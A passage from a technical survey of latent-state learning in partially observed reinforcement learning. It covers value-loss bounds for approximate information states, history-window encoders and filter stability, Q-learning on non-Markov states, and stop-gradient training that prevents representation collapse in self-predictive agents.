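Subramanian and colleagues prove both bounds with these constants by working backward from the last step of a finite task and then letting the task's length grow. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ under total variation can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the transition term can grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Abel and coauthors' earlier bound, from 2016, covers merged states in fully observed tasks and grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

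If an encoder satisfies Rec exactly, an agent can check its observation predictions instead of its latent-state predictions. If its prediction of the next observation is within $\delta$ in total variation, its prediction of the next latent state is also within $\delta$.

Rounding the belief state to a grid also fits this scheme. Nearby beliefs have similar optimal values. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, restate an older result that the optimal value changes by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ per unit of distance, where the distance adds up the absolute differences between two beliefs. They use it to estimate a policy's value from recorded data. The data then have to cover every group of nearby beliefs, instead of every history, provided that the policy and its value change smoothly with the belief. For planning on rounded beliefs,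 Subramanian and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\frac{2\epsilon R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{6\gamma\epsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the rounding error. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a rounding error of 0.01 gives a bound of 5.6, more than half of the largest possible value.

### A worked case

Take $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and therefore values between 0 and 10. Let $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.02$ in total variation, and $\kappa = 10$. Then

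$$\frac{0.05 + 0.9 \cdot 10 \cdot 0.02}{0.1} = \frac{0.05 + 0.18}{0.1} = 2.3.$$

The latent model's values are within 2.3 of the true ones, and its best policy loses at most 4.6. These are weak guarantees for a model that predicts rewards to within 5% of their range and misplaces 2% of the probability.

The constants depend on how total variation is defined. Subramanian and colleagues omit the usual factor of one half, which doubles $\delta$ and halves $\kappa$. If the 0.02 already uses their definition, $\kappa$ is 5 and the two bounds are 1.4 and 2.8.

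Some tasks come fairly close to the bound. Suppose that an agent's first action puts it on one of two tracks, and that nothing it does afterward matters. Track A pays 0.45 per step and has a 4% chance at each step of ending in a state that pays nothing forever. Track B pays 0.55 and has a 4% chance of ending in a state that pays 1 forever. The encoder merges the tracks. With equal weights, the averaged model pays 0.5 and gives each ending a 2% chance, so $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$ are exactly the numbers above. The model values the merged state at 5, while the true values are

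$$V_A = \frac{0.45}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.96} \approx 3.3, \qquad V_B = \frac{0.55 + 0.9 \cdot 0.04 \cdot 10}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.96} \approx 6.7.$$

Since the first action looks irrelevant in the model, the agent may choose track A and lose $0.9 \cdot 3.4 \approx 3.0$, about two thirds of the bound. The bound is therefore large because small errors in the same direction add up over the agent's horizon, not because the derivation is careless.

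In the treasure problem, on the other hand, the bound is far too pessimistic. In the latent state "3 or more", opening the favored door is worth between 0.94 and almost 1, so a model that predicts 0.97 has $\epsilon = 0.03$. The chance that another reading lowers the lead to 2 is between 0 and 0.154, so a model that predicts 0.077 has $\delta = 0.077$. Latent values run from 0, after the episode ends, to 0.97. The loss bound is

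$$\frac{2(0.03 + 0.9 \cdot 0.97 \cdot 0.077)}{0.1} \approx 1.9,$$

three times the value of the whole task, which is about 0.61 at the start. The true loss is zero, because the model's best policy still opens a door as soon as one side leads by 3.

Part of the slack arises because $\kappa$ uses the largest difference in value anywhere, while the model moves probability only between "3 or more" and "2", whose values differ by 0.14. Subramanian and colleagues also prove a tighter version that replaces $\kappa\delta$ with the largest actual error in the expected next value, which reduces the loss bound to about 0.8. That is still more than the task is worth. The rest of the slack comes from taking the worst case over all histories, including leads of 4 and more that this agent never reaches.

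The bound is looser for longer horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and values between 0 and 100, the bound on the value error is 203, which exceeds the whole range of values and so guarantees nothing.

### Keeping the last k steps

A window of the last $k$ actions and observations is the simplest encoder with memory. It usually fails ZP, and whether it is a good approximation depends on how fast old observations lose their influence on the belief, which is called filter stability.

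*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) assumes that updating any two beliefs with the same action and observation shrinks the distance between them to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous value. The same $\rho$, between 0 and 1, applies to all beliefs, actions and observations. Two histories with the same last $k$ steps then have beliefs at most $(1-\rho)^k$ apart.

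To see where such a factor comes from, suppose the treasure moves to the other door with probability 1/4 before each reading. Accounting for this possible move halves the difference between any two beliefs in "left" and brings both into the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Within that range, a reading can increase the difference by a factor of at most 1.21. Each step therefore multiplies the difference by at most 0.604, and after ten steps at most 0.0064 of the original difference remains.

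There is no such guarantee when the treasure never moves. A "left" reading can increase the difference between two beliefs. For example, beliefs of 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.23 and 0.50 after the reading. A window with equally many "left" and "right" readings gives no information about the treasure's location, so the belief depends entirely on older readings. The T-maze has the same problem.

Anjarlekar and colleagues also state a quick test for stability, which is too lenient as printed. For a table of probabilities, the Dobrushin coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two rows, and a larger overlap means more mixing (their text has this backward). They state that filter stability holds if

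$$(1 - \text{overlap of the transitions})\,(1 - \text{overlap of the observations}) < 1.$$

For the treasure that never moves, the transition overlap is 0 and the sensor overlap is 0.3. The product used in the test is 0.7, so the problem passes, even though a single reading can make two beliefs differ more.

If the stability assumption does hold and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, Anjarlekar and colleagues bound the gap between the optimal value of the POMDP and that of the MDP on windows by

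$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^k}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma(1-\rho)^k}{(1-\gamma)\big((1-\gamma)+\gamma(1-\rho)^k\big)}.$$

In *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain the simpler bound

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^k}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from a weaker assumption. They require only that two histories with the same window have beliefs within $(1-\rho)^k$ of each other, so an individual step may drive beliefs apart.

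Anjarlekar and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on earlier ones that grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The improvement matters only for short windows. As the window length $k$ grows, the $(1-\rho)^k$ in the denominator of the second term goes to zero, and the sum converges to Huang and colleagues' bound. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with the factor 0.604 from the moving treasure and a window of ten steps, the two bounds are 1.22 and 1.28.

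The simpler bound falls below 0.1 once the window reaches 16 steps. There are 65,536 such windows with one action and two possible observations, and about $4 \times 10^{25}$ with four actions and ten possible observations, which is too many to store in a table.

An agent that learns on windows faces a further mismatch, because the window MDP assigns one belief to each window, but the data come from the real process, where the next observation depends on the full history. Anjarlekar and colleagues show that ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each value estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step, still works approximately. If the beliefs behind a window are close together, so are their expected rewards and next-step probabilities.

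Their algorithm alternates between estimating the current policy's value by TD learning and shifting the policy toward actions with high estimated values. They bound the regret, the accumulated shortfall from the optimal value over $T$ steps. The bound has two terms proportional to $T$, one from the limits of the linear value estimates and one from truncating the history, and a third term of order $T^{3/4}\log T$. With more training, the third term becomes negligible per step, while the first two stay constant per step.

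Huang and colleagues replace the linear estimates with a neural network. Their network learns from successive steps of a single run with random restarts, while earlier work on neural networks for POMDPs assumed independent samples. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the amount of training, with a separate term for the truncated history. That term depends on the window length, so more data can't reduce it unless the window also grows.

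### Small latent spaces and larger tasks

A longer window reduces the approximation error but gives the agent more latent states to learn about. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study this trade-off when the agent trains on small tasks and then faces larger ones.

They replace the worst case over histories with an average, weighted by how often a policy visits each history and takes each action there. If $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the average reward and transition errors, the loss is at most

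$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum\Big(\epsilon_r + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\epsilon_p V_{\max}\Big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The sum has one term for the visits of the optimal policy and one for the visits of the policy learned from the latent model.

In the treasure problem, if the latent model describes a lead of exactly 3, it makes no error on any history that either policy visits, so the bound on the loss is zero and therefore exact.

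Weighting errors by visits also allows much coarser encoders. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a corridor in which the agent has to keep walking left to reach a reward, and they merge all positions before the goal into one state. Suppose there are 20 positions and the agent visits them equally often. The averaged model then ends the episode with probability 1/20 at every step. The error, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, is 0.1 at each of the first 19 positions and 1.9 at the last. The average error is 0.19, a tenth of the worst case.

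The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the policy. If the agent always walked right, it would never see a reward, and merging the entire task into a single state would produce no error. Applying the bound requires knowing which histories the optimal policy visits, which an agent doesn't know until it has solved the task.

To handle transfer to larger tasks, Mustakim and Lehnert add an error term for the difference between the averaged models of the training and test tasks. Their main example is a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent never sees its position, only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. Eight latent states, one for each direction of travel, are enough for nearly optimal play at any distance. The agent starts at most three steps from the goal in training and farther away in testing. The encoder uses the last few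 actions and observations, and a window of one or two steps led to many more wrong moves than a window of four.

Mustakim and Lehnert use the bound to derive a U-shaped relation between the number of latent states and the loss. With few states, the encoder merges histories that need different actions, and with many, the agent reaches latent states in the test task that it hardly saw in training. The derivation assumes that the visit frequencies of the training and test tasks are random draws from a uniform distribution, which may not fit real pairs of tasks. They conclude that a small, finite set of latent states is necessary for generalizing to more complex tasks. This doesn't follow from an upper bound on the loss, because an agent with many latent states may do much better than its bound.

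### Good policies without a Markov state

An encoder can violate ZP by a wide margin and still lose nothing. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the optimal value of action $a$ after history $h$, and suppose the encoder merges two histories only if these values differ by at most $\eta$ for every action. Let $\bar Q(z,a)$ be the optimal action values in the averaged model, and let $e$ now be the largest gap between $Q^*(h,a)$ and $\bar Q(\phi(h),a)$.

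The averaged model averages over the histories in a latent state. Replacing one history's value with an average over all of them costs at most $\eta$. The values at the next step are off by at most $e$, which counts as $\gamma e$. So $e \le \eta + \gamma e$, and

$$\big|Q^*(h,a) - \bar Q(\phi(h),a)\big| \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that follows the averaged model may choose an action whose optimal value is as much as $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the best action. It can do so at every step, so its total loss is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

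The argument uses neither RP nor ZP, and it holds for any weights. If $\eta = 0$, the averaged model gives the exact action values whatever policy gathered the data. This is why merging a reward of 0.9 now with a reward of 1 at the next step did no harm in the earlier example.

Hutter built his theory of extreme state aggregation on this idea. He showed that the averaged model can solve the original task even if the latent states are not Markov, as long as the latent state is enough to represent the solution approximately. The required number of latent states then has a limit that doesn't depend on the environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, one can divide the range of each action's value into intervals of width $\eta = \epsilon(1-\gamma)^2/2$ and merge all histories that fall into the same interval for every action. The loss is at most $\epsilon$, and the number of latent states is at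 most about

$$\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this comes to 16 million. The same number is enough for a card game and for a simulation of the weather, but it grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Preserving only the optimal action is not enough. In Hutter's two-state example, merging the states preserved the optimal action, but the averaged model still ranked the wrong action highest.

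*Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also defines a good latent state by what an agent can compute from it, without requiring it to predict the next latent state. The definition starts with a set of questions about the past and future, such as whether a user prefers one film to another. An encoder is a descriptive history representation if its latent state gives the same distribution of answers to these questions as the full history. The belief state meets this definition, with one question for each hidden state, and so do the core tests of a PSR.

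Tennenholtz and colleagues claim that if the answers determine some quantity, such as the value of every policy, then the latent state determines it too. This is true if all histories share the same questions, but their definitions don't require that. Each history can have its own set of relevant questions, and the latent state doesn't have to determine which set applies. Suppose the only relevant question is $q_1$ for one history and $q_2$ for another, and the answer is "yes" both times. A constant encoder is then enough to answer every relevant question, even if the two histories have different values.

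In the training method of Tennenholtz and colleagues, a question generator uses the rest of a recorded episode to produce questions with known answers. A second component answers them from the latent state alone, and a third chooses the agent's actions. The encoder's training signal combines reward with the quality of the answers. The researchers apply the method to film ratings and shopping reviews, where the latent state is a written profile of the user, and report better recommendations. The profile is readable, but its quality depends on whether the questions cover what matters for the decision.

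### Random and time-varying policies

When the latent state is not an information state, random or time-varying latent policies can outperform deterministic policies that stay fixed over time, and a small example shows by how much. The hidden state is X or Y, and the agent receives the same observation in both. In X, action $a$ gives a reward of $1$ and moves the agent to Y, while action $b$ gives $-1$ and leaves it in X. In Y, $b$ gives $1$ and moves the agent to X, while $a$ gives $-1$ and leaves it in Y. The agent starts in X, its latent state is constant, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

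| Latent policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always $b$ | -10 |
| Always $a$ | -8 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Alternate $a$ and $b$ | 10 |

An agent that always repeats one action gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong. An agent that chooses actions at random keeps getting out of such states. An agent that alternates between actions does as well as any policy with access to the full history, because it uses the step number in place of the memory that the encoder lacks.

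Sinha and Mahajan attribute these gains to the agent's lack of perfect recall. At each step the agent no longer has some information that it used earlier, so its successive decisions resemble those of a team whose members know different things. Its action in a latent state also affects which hidden states it will be in when it returns to that latent state. The agent therefore can't choose the best action for each latent state separately.

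Sinha and Mahajan prove that if a policy can change with time, making it random gives no further advantage. The best time-varying policy comes from planning over the joint distribution of the hidden state and the latent state. This distribution evolves predictably once the policy is fixed, so a designer can compute the whole plan in advance. The calculation requires a known model, which a learning agent doesn't have.

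### What Q-learning converges to

Ordinary Q-learning on latent states can't find random or time-varying policies. Like the regularized version, it converges to the solution of the averaged model under the same conditions. Sinha and Mahajan show that the weights in this average are the long-run frequencies under the policy that gathers the data.

In the X and Y example, suppose that this policy picks $a$ 60% of the time. The agent then spends 40% of its time in X and 60% in Y. The average reward is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$. Q-learning converges to

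$$\bar Q(b) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2, \qquad \bar Q(a) = -0.2 + 0.9 \cdot 2 = 1.6.$$

The resulting policy always picks $b$ and earns -10, although its estimated value is 2. If the data-gathering policy had picked $a$ only 40% of the time, Q-learning would have selected $a$. In both cases, Q-learning selects the action that appears less often in the data.

The loss bound still applies, because the averaged model is an approximate information state for some $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Here $\delta$ is zero, since there is only one latent state, but $\epsilon$ is 1.2. The bound is therefore 24, which is more than the difference of 20 between the best and worst possible values. But if the encoder preserves optimal action values, Q-learning converges to the correct values from any such data, even if the latent state is not Markov.

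In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, Kara (2026) extends the analysis to linear value estimates on general non-Markov processes. TD learning for a fixed policy converges if the process settles into stable long-run frequencies and the influence of its past fades fast enough. The limit is the one it would reach on a Markov process built from those frequencies. Q-learning with linear estimates may not converge, even in an ordinary MDP, but it does if the features sort the states into bins. For windows of recent steps, Kara bounds the error of the learned policy values with one term for the linear estimates and another for the lost history. The second term depends on filter stability.

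Actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy directly using learned value estimates, can find random latent policies. But Sinha and Mahajan point out that if the value estimates depend only on the latent state, the method improves the policy's value in the averaged model, which may differ from its real value.

### What the Markov requirement adds

An encoder that preserves optimal values is specific to one reward function and one discount factor. The history that leads to a reward of 0.9 now and the one that leads to a reward of 1 at the next step have equal values only at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they are worth 0.9 and 0.5. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.9 but the later reward doubles, they are worth 0.9 and 1.8. The encoder has merged these histories, so the agent has to learn a new encoder in either case. Under ZP, the latent transitions remain correct when the reward changes. If the new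 reward satisfies RP, the agent only has to learn a new reward function and plan again.

The Markov requirement also matters for judging policies other than the optimal one. Suppose an encoder merges two situations in which the agent can earn a reward of 1 at the next step by pressing one of two buttons. In the first, only one button works, and in the second, both do. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both situations are worth 0.9 under the optimal policy, whatever the agent does now. Under a policy that presses the wrong button, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.9, but the averaged model with equal weights predicts 0.45 for both. A planner using this model to predict what happens if a controller fails would get the wrong answer. An approximate information state does not have this problem, because the value bound that Subramanian and colleagues prove holds for every latent policy, with $\kappa$ computed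 from that policy's own value function.

The same difficulty arises during learning, because an agent in training doesn't yet act optimally. TD learning uses the estimated value of the next latent state in its target. If the current policy picks a button at random, the two situations are worth 0.45 and 0.9, but they share an estimate of about 0.68. The target is then biased for every earlier state that leads to only one of them. With RP and ZP, the Bellman equation on latent states is correct for every latent policy, so sharing an estimate doesn't bias the targets at any point in training.

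Finally, deciding which histories an encoder can merge without changing the optimal values requires knowing those values, which the agent is still trying to learn. RP and ZP involve only the next reward and the next latent state, so an agent can train toward them long before it has a good policy, using any experience that covers the relevant histories and actions.

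## How are Markov latent states learned from experience?

An agent can train an encoder toward reward prediction (RP) and next-latent-state prediction (ZP) on recorded steps, each consisting of a history, an action, and the observation and reward that followed. RP is an ordinary prediction problem because the recorded reward doesn't depend on the encoder. ZP is harder because the encoder also produces the next latent state, so training can lower the prediction error by changing the target.

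### The constant solution

Let $g$ be a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The usual loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\phi(h),a) - \phi(h')\rVert^2.$$

If the encoder maps every history to the same point and $g$ returns that point, the loss is zero. *SJEPA* (2026) states this as a proposition and adds that penalizing complicated latent dynamics makes the problem worse, since a latent state that never changes has the simplest dynamics. Researchers call this failure representation collapse, and it can also happen by degrees. For example, halving all latent states and predictions cuts the loss to a quarter without changing the information in the latent states.

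A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence of a good encoder. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports an extreme case with LeWM, a latent world model whose regularizer pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. Without the regularizer, the prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but a planner that used the model succeeded less often on all four tasks. Its success rate fell from 92% to 2%, from 88% to 40%, from 55.6% to 18%, and from 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the drops are large.

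### Remedies and the conditions they pursue

One remedy is to make the encoder also predict something it can't change, such as the reward or the next observation. A value loss, which trains the encoder to support accurate estimates of future reward, has a similar effect. Another remedy, the stop-gradient technique, keeps the same loss but treats the target $\phi(h')$ as a constant when computing gradients, so that training improves the prediction without moving the target toward it.

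| Training loss | Condition it pursues | When a constant encoder minimizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | value preservation | when the history doesn't affect them |
| Reward | RP | when the history doesn't affect expected reward |
| Next latent state, squared error | the mean in ZP | always |
| Next latent state, KL divergence | ZP | always |
| Next observation | OP | when the history doesn't help predict it |
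| Current observation | the latent state determines the latest observation | when the observation never changes |

The last row describes reconstruction, which is common in world models that learn from images. Ni and colleagues prove that reconstruction and ZP together imply OP, because an agent that can predict its next latent state and recover the observation from that state can also predict the observation.

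No method in Ni and colleagues' survey trains for ZM alone, which even a constant encoder satisfies. An encoder that satisfies ZP also satisfies ZM. Allen and colleagues use inverse-model and contrastive losses to train for a condition that is also stronger than ZM.

DeepMDP, published by Gelada and coauthors in 2019, was an early attempt to train neural networks for reward prediction (RP) and latent prediction (ZP) in fully observed tasks. It let gradients flow through the prediction target. According to Ni and colleagues, training on these two losses alone in a toy task tended to get stuck where the latent prediction loss was zero. On Atari games, Gelada and coauthors improved a value-learning agent by adding the two losses, though including the reward loss made little difference. Without the value loss, the agent did poorly until they added reconstruction.

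MuZero, a planning agent from 2020, trains its latent model to predict rewards, values and good actions, with no loss on the next latent state. EfficientZero later added this loss and made two other changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that all three changes helped and that the latent prediction loss helped most.

### ZP and correct values imply RP

Ni and colleagues explain why the reward loss made so little difference in DeepMDP. Suppose that an encoder satisfies ZP and that the agent has learned a function $Q(z,a)$ that gives the optimal value of every action after every history. The Bellman equation for histories is

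$$Q(\phi(h),a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid h,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(\phi(h'),a').$$

We can solve it for the reward. Grouping the observations by the latent state they lead to, and then using ZP, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] = Q(z,a) - \gamma \sum_{z'} P_z(z' \mid z,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(z',a').$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $z$, so RP holds. An agent that trains on values and latent predictions therefore learns a self-predictive encoder without a reward model.

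Both assumptions matter. The encoder that merged a reward of 0.9 now with a reward of 1 at the next step gave correct values at $\gamma = 0.9$ but violated ZP, and RP also failed. The constant encoder in the coin game satisfied ZP but couldn't represent the values, which depend on the coin.

If the values are off by at most $\alpha$ and the latent transitions by at most $\delta$, Ni and colleagues bound the reward error by

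$$(1+\gamma)\alpha + \gamma\kappa\delta,$$

where $\kappa$ again measures how strongly the value depends on the latent state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this comes to 0.37, a lot for rewards between 0 and 1.

The theorem describes the end of training, but at the start the values are wrong. In a task that gives a reward only on success, an agent that has never succeeded has received only zero rewards, so a constant encoder with a predicted value of zero fits its data perfectly. The latent prediction loss doesn't penalize this collapse, so something else has to prevent it until the agent receives its first nonzero reward.

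### The minimalist algorithm

Ni and colleagues build an algorithm on this result that adds a single loss to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent has an encoder $\phi$, a policy $\pi$, a value network $Q$ and a latent predictor $g$. A bar marks a copy of a network through which no gradient flows. For each recorded step $(h,a,o',r)$, the version for continuous actions works as follows:

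1. Form the next history $h' = (h,a,o')$ and encode it with the copy, giving $\bar z' = \bar\phi(h')$.
2. Compute the value target $y = r + \gamma \bar Q(\bar z', \bar\pi(\bar z'))$.
3. Compute the value loss $\big(Q(\phi(h),a) - y\big)^2$.
4. Compute the policy loss $-\bar Q\big(\bar\phi(h), \pi(\phi(h))\big)$, which is low when the policy picks an action that the frozen value network rates highly.
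5. Compute the latent prediction loss $\lVert g(\phi(h),a) - \bar z' \rVert^2$.
6. Add the three losses, with a weight $\lambda$ on the last one, and move all the networks one small step down the gradient of the sum.

After each change to the encoder, its copy is updated by $\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\bar\phi + (1-\tau)\phi$. With $\tau = 0$ the copy always matches the encoder, and Ni and colleagues call the target detached. With $\tau$ between 0 and 1 the copy is an exponential moving average (EMA) of past encoders and changes more slowly.

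The algorithm leaves out reward models, planning, multi-step predictions and the extra projection layers of earlier methods. It also makes it easy to compare ways of training the encoder. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an agent that learns its encoder from values alone, and predicting $o'$ in step 5 gives an observation-predictive agent. Everything else stays the same, so differences in performance come from how the encoder is trained.

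### Why stopping the gradient prevents collapse

A small example shows the effect. Let the observation $x$ be a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let successive observations have correlation $\rho$. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $\theta$. If gradients flow through the target, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta w x - w x')^2\big] = w^2(\theta^2 - 2\theta\rho + 1).$$

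The best predictor has $\theta = \rho$, which leaves a loss of $w^2(1-\rho^2)$. Unless the next observation is perfectly predictable, training lowers this loss by shrinking $w$ to zero.

If the target's weight is instead held fixed at $\bar w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2\theta(\theta w - \bar w\rho)$. This is zero when $\theta = \rho$ and $\bar w = w$, so the encoder doesn't change. The prediction error is the same as before, but training can no longer reduce it by shrinking $w$.

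Ni and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. Let $x_t$ be a vector that lists the last $k$ observations and actions. The encoder is $z_t = W^\top x_t$, and the predictor is $B^\top z_t + C^\top a_t$. Write $e$ for the prediction minus the fixed target. If the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, its gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_t e^\top] = 0.$$

Up to a constant factor, the encoder's weights change at the rate $\dot W = -\mathbb{E}[x_t e^\top]B^\top$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives

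$$W^\top \dot W = -\mathbb{E}[z_t e^\top]B^\top = 0,$$

so $W^\top W$ never changes. This is the encoder's Gram matrix, which holds the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. Columns that start out perpendicular and of length 1 stay that way, and an encoder that starts with full rank keeps it.

The result depends on strong assumptions: both networks are linear, the encoder sees a fixed window, there is no value loss, the training steps are infinitely small, and the predictor adapts instantly. It extends a result that Tang and coauthors proved for fully observed tasks without actions. *TD-JEPA* (2025) extends the idea to predictions of the more distant future, where the target itself contains a prediction. Its theorem also assumes that the predictor reaches its optimum before each encoder step.

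Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that $W$ keeps full rank. This rules out the trivial encoder $W = 0$, but the encoder may still lose information the agent needs. For example, if one column of $W$ reads only a pixel that is always black, the column keeps length 1, but its output is always zero and minimizing the loss does not change it.

As a check, Ni and colleagues trained linear encoders with two latent dimensions on a fully observed task and a partially observed one, with 100 random seeds. The encoder's two columns stayed close to perpendicular with either kind of stop-gradient target. The cosine of the angle between them was several orders of magnitude smaller than when gradients flowed through the target.

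### The double-sampling problem

In a random environment, the squared error has a second flaw. Let $m(h,a)$ be the average next latent state after history $h$ and action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - z'\rVert^2 = \lVert g - m(h,a)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z' - m(h,a)\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the ideal loss to minimize. The second is the variance of the next latent state, which no predictor can remove. The practical loss is therefore an upper bound on the ideal loss, and the two are equal if the next observation is certain.

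Suppose the latent state records a new fair coin toss at each step as 0 or 1. ZP holds because nothing in the history helps predict the next toss. The best prediction is one half, which gives an ideal loss of zero but a practical loss of 1/4. A constant encoder makes both losses zero. If gradients flow through the target, minimizing the practical loss therefore pushes the encoder to discard the toss, even when the reward depends on it.

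Two independent successors of the same history would solve the problem. If $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are such successors, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-z'_1)^\top(g-z'_2)\big] = \lVert g - m(h,a)\rVert^2,$$

with no variance term. But an agent sees only one successor of each history and can't go back to draw another. This is the double-sampling problem, which also affects value learning. A simulator that can return to a saved state avoids it.

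Stopping the gradient through the target helps here too, because the variance term then no longer affects the encoder's update. An encoder and predictor that match the mean are then a stationary point of training, whereas training can move away from them if gradients flow through the target. The constant encoder also matches the mean, so it is a stationary point too, and the latent prediction loss alone can't move training away from it.

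Matching the mean is still weaker than ZP. Suppose the next latent state is certain to be 0 after one history, and is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability after another. An encoder can merge the two histories without raising the squared error of its mean prediction. If the reward at the next step is 1 in latent states $-1$ and $1$ and 0 in state 0, the first history has value 0 and the second has value 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The predicted mean is 0 in both cases, so only the value loss would separate the histories.

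The KL divergence measures how far one whole distribution is from another, so minimizing it targets ZP itself. With finitely many latent states, the practical loss is the average of $-\log P_z(z' \mid z,a)$, which equals the ideal KL loss plus the entropy $H(z' \mid h,a)$. Since this entropy is never negative, the practical loss is an upper bound on the ideal one. In the coin example, the two differ by one bit. This bound has the same problem as the earlier one, and neither shows which loss will work better in a random environment.

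A predictor of the mean can also give wrong results when an agent applies it repeatedly. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) gives the example $z' = z^2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from $z=0$, the predictor $z^2$ gives 0 after one step and after two. The true mean after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the noise from the first, and that square averages 1.

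For linear dynamics, applying the predicted mean repeatedly gives the correct mean, but the error still grows with the number of steps. When Wang and colleagues fitted $z' = 0.9z + \varepsilon$, the squared error was 0.998 at one step and 5.10 at sixteen, close to a perfect model's expected error of $(1-0.9^{32})/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.08$ at sixteen steps. Penalties that keep the latent states spread out don't reduce this error, because for a given encoder they don't affect the predictor.

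### Value losses and random models

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a separate double-sampling problem in the value loss. A MuZero-style loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with a value computed from the real environment. Averaged over the model's samples, this loss equals the intended loss plus the variance of the value under the model. Training therefore favors models that are less random than the environment.

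In this case the extra randomness comes from the model, which an agent can sample any number of times. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance from several samples and subtract it. Their printed formula is exact for two samples but subtracts too much for more. The mean of four samples has a quarter of the variance of a single sample, but the formula subtracts three quarters of the single-sample variance on average.

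The correction doesn't fix the value function. Suppose the model is perfect and two successor states, worth 0 and 1, are equally likely. The loss pairs a successor sampled from the model with one sampled independently from the environment, so each state's target is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If the agent reaches these states in no other way, it learns a value of one half for both. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function with ordinary TD learning and using the corrected loss only for the model.

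A deterministic model has no such variance, and the paper proves that one is enough to predict expected values one step ahead, even in a random environment. This supports the common practice of using deterministic latent models. In the paper's experiments, random models performed better in some environments.

### Experiments from 2024

Ni and colleagues first tested their minimalist agent on MuJoCo, a set of simulated walking and running tasks in which the agent sees the complete state. They compared it with the value-only agent and with ALM(3), a strong method that also predicts latent states but uses a reward model and plans three steps ahead. With 12 seeds and 500,000 steps, the minimalist agent learned about as fast as ALM(3) on Ant and faster on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and it far outperformed the value-only agent on these tasks. ALM(3) did better on Humanoid, which has 376 observation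 dimensions. Squared error and both directions of the KL divergence gave similar results, as expected in nearly deterministic tasks.

Letting gradients flow through the target lowered returns on every task. Ni and colleagues measured collapse by computing the rank, or number of independent directions, of a batch of 512 latent states with 50 dimensions each. With squared error, the rank fell from 50 to a low value, falling further on tasks with larger observations. Stop-gradient targets largely prevented this. The rank fell less with the KL losses than with squared error.

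The second experiment added between 16 and 256 dimensions of Gaussian noise to the observations. As the noise grew, the observation-predictive agents got worse much faster than the self-predictive ones. This fits the theory, because observation-predictive agents have to predict the noise, while self-predictive agents can leave it out of their encoding. But the value-only agent did worse still, although it doesn't have to predict the noise either. Evidently, being free to ignore noise isn't enough for an encoder to learn which parts of the observation to keep. With 128 noise dimensions on Ant, all methods did badly.

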